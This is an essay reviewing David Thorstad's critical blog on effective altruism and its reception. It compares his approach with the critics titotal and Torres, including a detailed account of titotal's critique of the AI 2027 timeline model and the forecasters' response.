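Thorstad replied on 29 December that he writes differently for different audiences. Effective altruists like to state their credences, meaning how probable they think each claim is, and when he writes for them he tries to be as precise as he can about how plausible he finds different claims. He does not do this in journal papers because his arguments there do not support an exact number, so referees would make him remove it, and because readers start from very different views. By calling the arguments he criticizes "inconclusive", he leaves readers to decide how badly they fail. He also said that most academic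 readers already find the claims he criticizes improbable and do not need reminding.

Thorstad gave an example from his paper on moral mathematics. In the submitted version, he wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk is "far from astronomical". After a referee found this too weak, Thorstad changed it to say that under many assumptions short-term projects are more valuable. He advised Chappell to write about the probabilities and theories they really disagree about, rather than elementary mistakes in multiplication.

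This explains why the paper contains no number, but it doesn't fully answer Chappell. As Mathers pointed out, an author can withhold his own probability and still tell readers how low it would have to be for the argument to work. Chappell is open to some criticism too, because he does more than explain how expected value works. In a passage Thorstad quotes, he writes that the time of perils hypothesis "can (and should)" shape our judgments of expected value, which assumes that the hypothesis has a probability worth counting.

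Other readers questioned whether Chappell's conclusion follows from expected value alone. One noted that an expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, so many moderate losses can offset one huge gain. Another argued that a wonderful future might be quite possible but very hard to make more likely. If averting extinction only delayed it by one second, ten billion people would gain about 317 years of life in total.

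Thorstad and Chappell have not settled whether each read the other correctly or, more importantly, who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad gives a strong and detailed claim about the far future a negligible probability until someone offers good reasons to raise it. Chappell thinks this is "stacking the deck", since reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Citing the researcher Carl Shulman, he finds it at least credible that civilization will become stable if it survives the next few centuries. But Thorstad was asking for an argument about the probability itself, and Chappell said he had nothing distinctive to add on that.

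### Praise and complaints

Much of the reaction on the Forum has been warm. In a comment on the May 2023 update, one reader said that the blog had helped him see how risk estimates could be too high by orders of magnitude. Another called it a model of useful outside criticism, but worried that the underlying papers were too technical for most people and offered to help pay for simpler versions if enough others shared the cost.

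The fullest response came in December 2024 from a reader called mhendric, who considered the blog the best criticism of effective altruism he had found and had changed his mind on a handful of issues because of it. He was disheartened that leading organizations such as Open Philanthropy and the career advice group 80,000 Hours had not visibly taken up the papers. In his view, the movement had acknowledged them briefly and then ignored them. He had expected longtermists to answer the paper on moral mathematics with new calculations that allowed for background risk and compared their projects with alternatives such as distributing malaria nets. He had seen none and asked readers to send him any they knew of. This is one reader's impression, but it is compatible with Thorstad's praise for the movement, since people can discuss a critic in 115 posts without changing how they calculate.

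Jonas Hallgren, who works on AI safety, liked that the criticism was in good faith but felt that Thorstad sometimes missed the main arguments. He asked why the paper on power-seeking AI did not cover newer ones, such as the argument that evolution would favor selfish AI systems. Thorstad replied that this was a different argument and would need its own paper. He added that he mostly picks arguments published in top journals or conferences, because academics distrust the rest and answering them has little career value. That makes sense for an academic, but some of the arguments that most influence his readers on the Forum may never be published in those venues.

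The part of "Human biodiversity" about Scott Alexander, who writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, had a much rougher reception. Thorstad had closed comments on the whole series, but readers could argue about it on the Forum. Evan Gaensbauer posted the link there in late 2024, and also on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the related rationalist community. He was posting it for someone in a private message group who did not want to do so. The link drew more than 20 comments in several weeks, and many downvotes.

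Gaensbauer suspected that some people voted it down simply to avoid linking the movement with race science, while others objected to the term or to his summary. He thought it was better to dislike the post because Thorstad had not made clear that most of Alexander's readers seem to oppose the views in question, and because he had taken an old, mostly joking post too seriously. Gaensbauer also agreed with a commenter who complained that Thorstad quoted shocking statements without arguing that they were false. Other commenters defended Thorstad's reading, and some thought the jokes reflected Alexander's real opinions.

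The most serious complaint was about a leaked private email that Alexander had allegedly written. Commenting on the December 2024 update, a reader called justsaying said that building a case on the email was unfair and unethical, and that the post damaged Thorstad's credibility on other subjects. Thorstad replied that the email was only one of his sources. He had labeled it as alleged, looked for credible denials and asked Alexander, who declined to comment. He had also credited Alexander with a well-known criticism of the reactionary right, and promised to correct any mistake and apologize publicly. These were reasonable precautions, although Alexander's silence does not prove that the email is genuine. Mathers mostly agreed with Thorstad about Alexander, and told justsaying that readers could judge the arguments about longtermism separately from this post.

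## How does it compare with other critical blogs?

Thorstad grants effective altruists most of their values but disputes the conclusions they draw from them. Two other critics, titotal and Émile P. Torres, start from different premises.

Titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who posts on Substack, the EA Forum and LessWrong. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed some of Titotal's recent work, including image prompts that defeat ChatGPT, a report arguing that AI is not yet taking over materials science (the subject of Titotal's doctorate), and a dating guide with a disclaimer that the blog is "usually about debunking singularity nerds". Titotal writes standalone posts about claims he thinks he can check, and tends to warn readers when he is outside his field.

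Torres is a philosopher who has written on the history of ideas about human extinction. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but mostly agreed within months. The post is largely about people and money. Torres brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom MacAskill had advised and who later went to prison for fraud. Torres also regards the AI company Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organization, and warns that its stock market launch will bring the movement billions of dollars. In a long post from December 2025, Torres argued that the movement is a cult.

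Of the two, titotal is closer to Thorstad in method. He often accepts the forecasters' data and general approach for the sake of argument, then tries to show that their conclusions don't follow. Both have also written about the same forecast.

### Titotal on AI 2027

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, Titotal (2025) examined the part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario that produces its dates. The forecasters were trying to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Titotal read the roughly 300 lines of code and wrote a critique almost as long as the forecasters' own explanation.

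The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements. The time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. The forecasters set it at 15 minutes to begin with and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In the version of the model that titotal criticized most, which had a weight of about 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

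4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The total never passes 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever it was at the start. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the central figures, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings and 44 months, and getting from 15 minutes to infinity takes one more month.

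A strange curve can still be a good approximation for a few years, but titotal found little evidence for this one. METR had only 11 data points, and when he fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, he could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at only 3–30%.

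Their second method, which they preferred, starts from the date when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They had fitted a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead. He first called this a falsehood, then apologized when he noticed that a table in their explanation listed those estimates. He still thought most readers would be misled.

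### The forecasters' reply

The forecasters replied in a comment at the time and in more detail in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The backwards test had exposed a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some small changes by the forecasters, the fixes moved Eli Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

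They did not accept that the model was bad, and now thought they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such a system arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They replied to the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable.

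The answer to the nanosecond test seems right. The argument about infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Lifland made some rough guesses about the difficulty of longer tasks before checking what they implied for the curve. Under those guesses, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. He concluded that the team's curve was too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones, but he had not found a better curve that was as simple.

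Titotal and AI Futures Project also disagreed about how to use a weak model. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on this one and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform the job market, even if they never put a number on it.

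A forecast can contain real errors without its dates being far wrong. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a similar milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team later judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

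The same team has argued with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and links to three debates between team members and either Narayanan or Kapoor.

### Thorstad on the same forecast

In Part 20 of "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad discusses the second method. Much of the time in that forecast comes from closing the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work, which takes 24.5 months on the central estimates, compared with about 18 months for the stage that extends METR's trend. The forecasters estimated each gap directly. Titotal pointed out an inconsistency in one of these estimates and said that nobody could validate guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, but he otherwise did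 not assess the gaps because he felt they were outside his expertise.

Throughout the series, Thorstad asks what evidence an author has given for an estimate, which he can do without an alternative model. Someone who only asks for evidence will not find a bug in the code. But the forecasters can respond to a bug by correcting a date, while they have no such simple way to respond to a complaint that their evidence is thin.

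The two critics' objections also apply to different arguments for worrying about AI. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a minimal argument that starts from at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Titotal's corrections don't affect this argument, because it doesn't depend on the *AI 2027* model. Thorstad's objection to probabilities given without argument, the subject of his dispute with Chappell, applies to it directly. But the objection is weaker here than against the time of perils hypothesis, because people who expect rapid progress in AI can point to a record of rapid progress.

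### Why so few academics do this

In May 2023, the reader mhendric asked Thorstad to recommend other critics who engaged with effective altruism as closely as he did. Thorstad replied that "prestige hierarchies" keep many people from writing good criticism, since a philosopher gains far more from a paper about a general theory than from one about that theory's implications for effective altruism. He added that effective altruists can't easily write this criticism themselves, because they don't have years to learn each theory.

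Thorstad did recommend papers by Richard Pettigrew, Emma Curran and another scholar, all from the Global Priorities Institute's working paper series. That fits his explanation, because the institute was partly meant to get academics working on such questions. Its closure in 2025 probably made the shortage worse.

Titotal and Torres do not need a journal's approval, but they have other constraints. Titotal wrote his critique of *AI 2027* in his spare time. Torres asks readers for money and wrote in September 2026 that 97 more paid subscribers would cover the year's bills. A writer who depends on subscribers has to hold a general audience, while Thorstad has a university salary and can write for fewer people.

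### Chappell's complaint about critics

Chappell thinks it would obviously be better if most people were slightly more impartial and paid slightly more attention to numbers and cost-effectiveness. He thinks many critics avoid saying whether they agree, and that prominent critics are being intellectually dishonest when they neither admit this nor argue against it.

He gives two examples. He asked the philosopher Alice Crary, an editor of *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, whether discouraging effective altruism was morally risky while children were dying of malaria for lack of donations. By his account, she would not seriously discuss it. He also compared the philosopher Leif Wenar's attacks on the charity evaluator GiveWell to bad arguments against vaccines, and he says Wenar dismissed the criticism as "extreme".

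Chappell admits that his question doesn't settle everything, since a small change in one direction can be an improvement even if the best outcome lies in the other. It also isn't a full answer to Torres, because someone can want people to give more, and to choose charities more carefully, while believing that this movement is harmful. Still, a critic who calls the movement a dangerous cult ought to say which of its ideas are worth keeping.

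The complaint mostly doesn't apply to Thorstad. He has said he supports using science, reason and evidence to solve global problems, and he started a series about what effective altruists do well. His arguments also depend on the habits of thought that Chappell wants to encourage. When Thorstad says that short-term projects may do more good than reducing existential risk, he is comparing their cost-effectiveness.

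Chappell could fairly make the narrower criticism that someone who reads only a few posts could easily miss how much Thorstad agrees with. The series "Getting it right" began more than two years after the blog, and most of the other series are about mistakes.

### Length, pace and shared premises

Thorstad, Titotal and Torres all write long posts. Titotal apologized for the length of his critique, and Torres's post on Anthropic runs to 7,200 words. Unlike the others, Thorstad often takes several posts to complete an argument, so a reader may have to wait months for the end of it.

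Thorstad's slow pace is a bigger handicap on AI than on philosophy, because delay matters much less for an argument about cumulative risk over a billion years. Titotal published his critique about two months after *AI 2027* came out, and by then Lifland had already released a revised model. By the time Part 20 reached the Forum, the forecasters had conceded several mistakes and published a new model. Titotal's post has a score of 286 on a copy of the Forum, while Part 20 had 14 in mid-2026. Some of that difference must come from timing, and from titotal posting his own critique while an unofficial account copied Thorstad's.

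Sharing premises with effective altruists helps Thorstad engage them, but it limits what he can argue. If he accepts that the best action is the one with the best consequences, he cannot object that this is the wrong way to think about what people owe one another. He leaves that kind of objection to the contributors to *The Good It Promises*. Mhendric, an admirer of Thorstad who has less patience with them, read about half of the book and thought it relied on buzzwords in place of arguments, a bit like "a vicious twitter thread".
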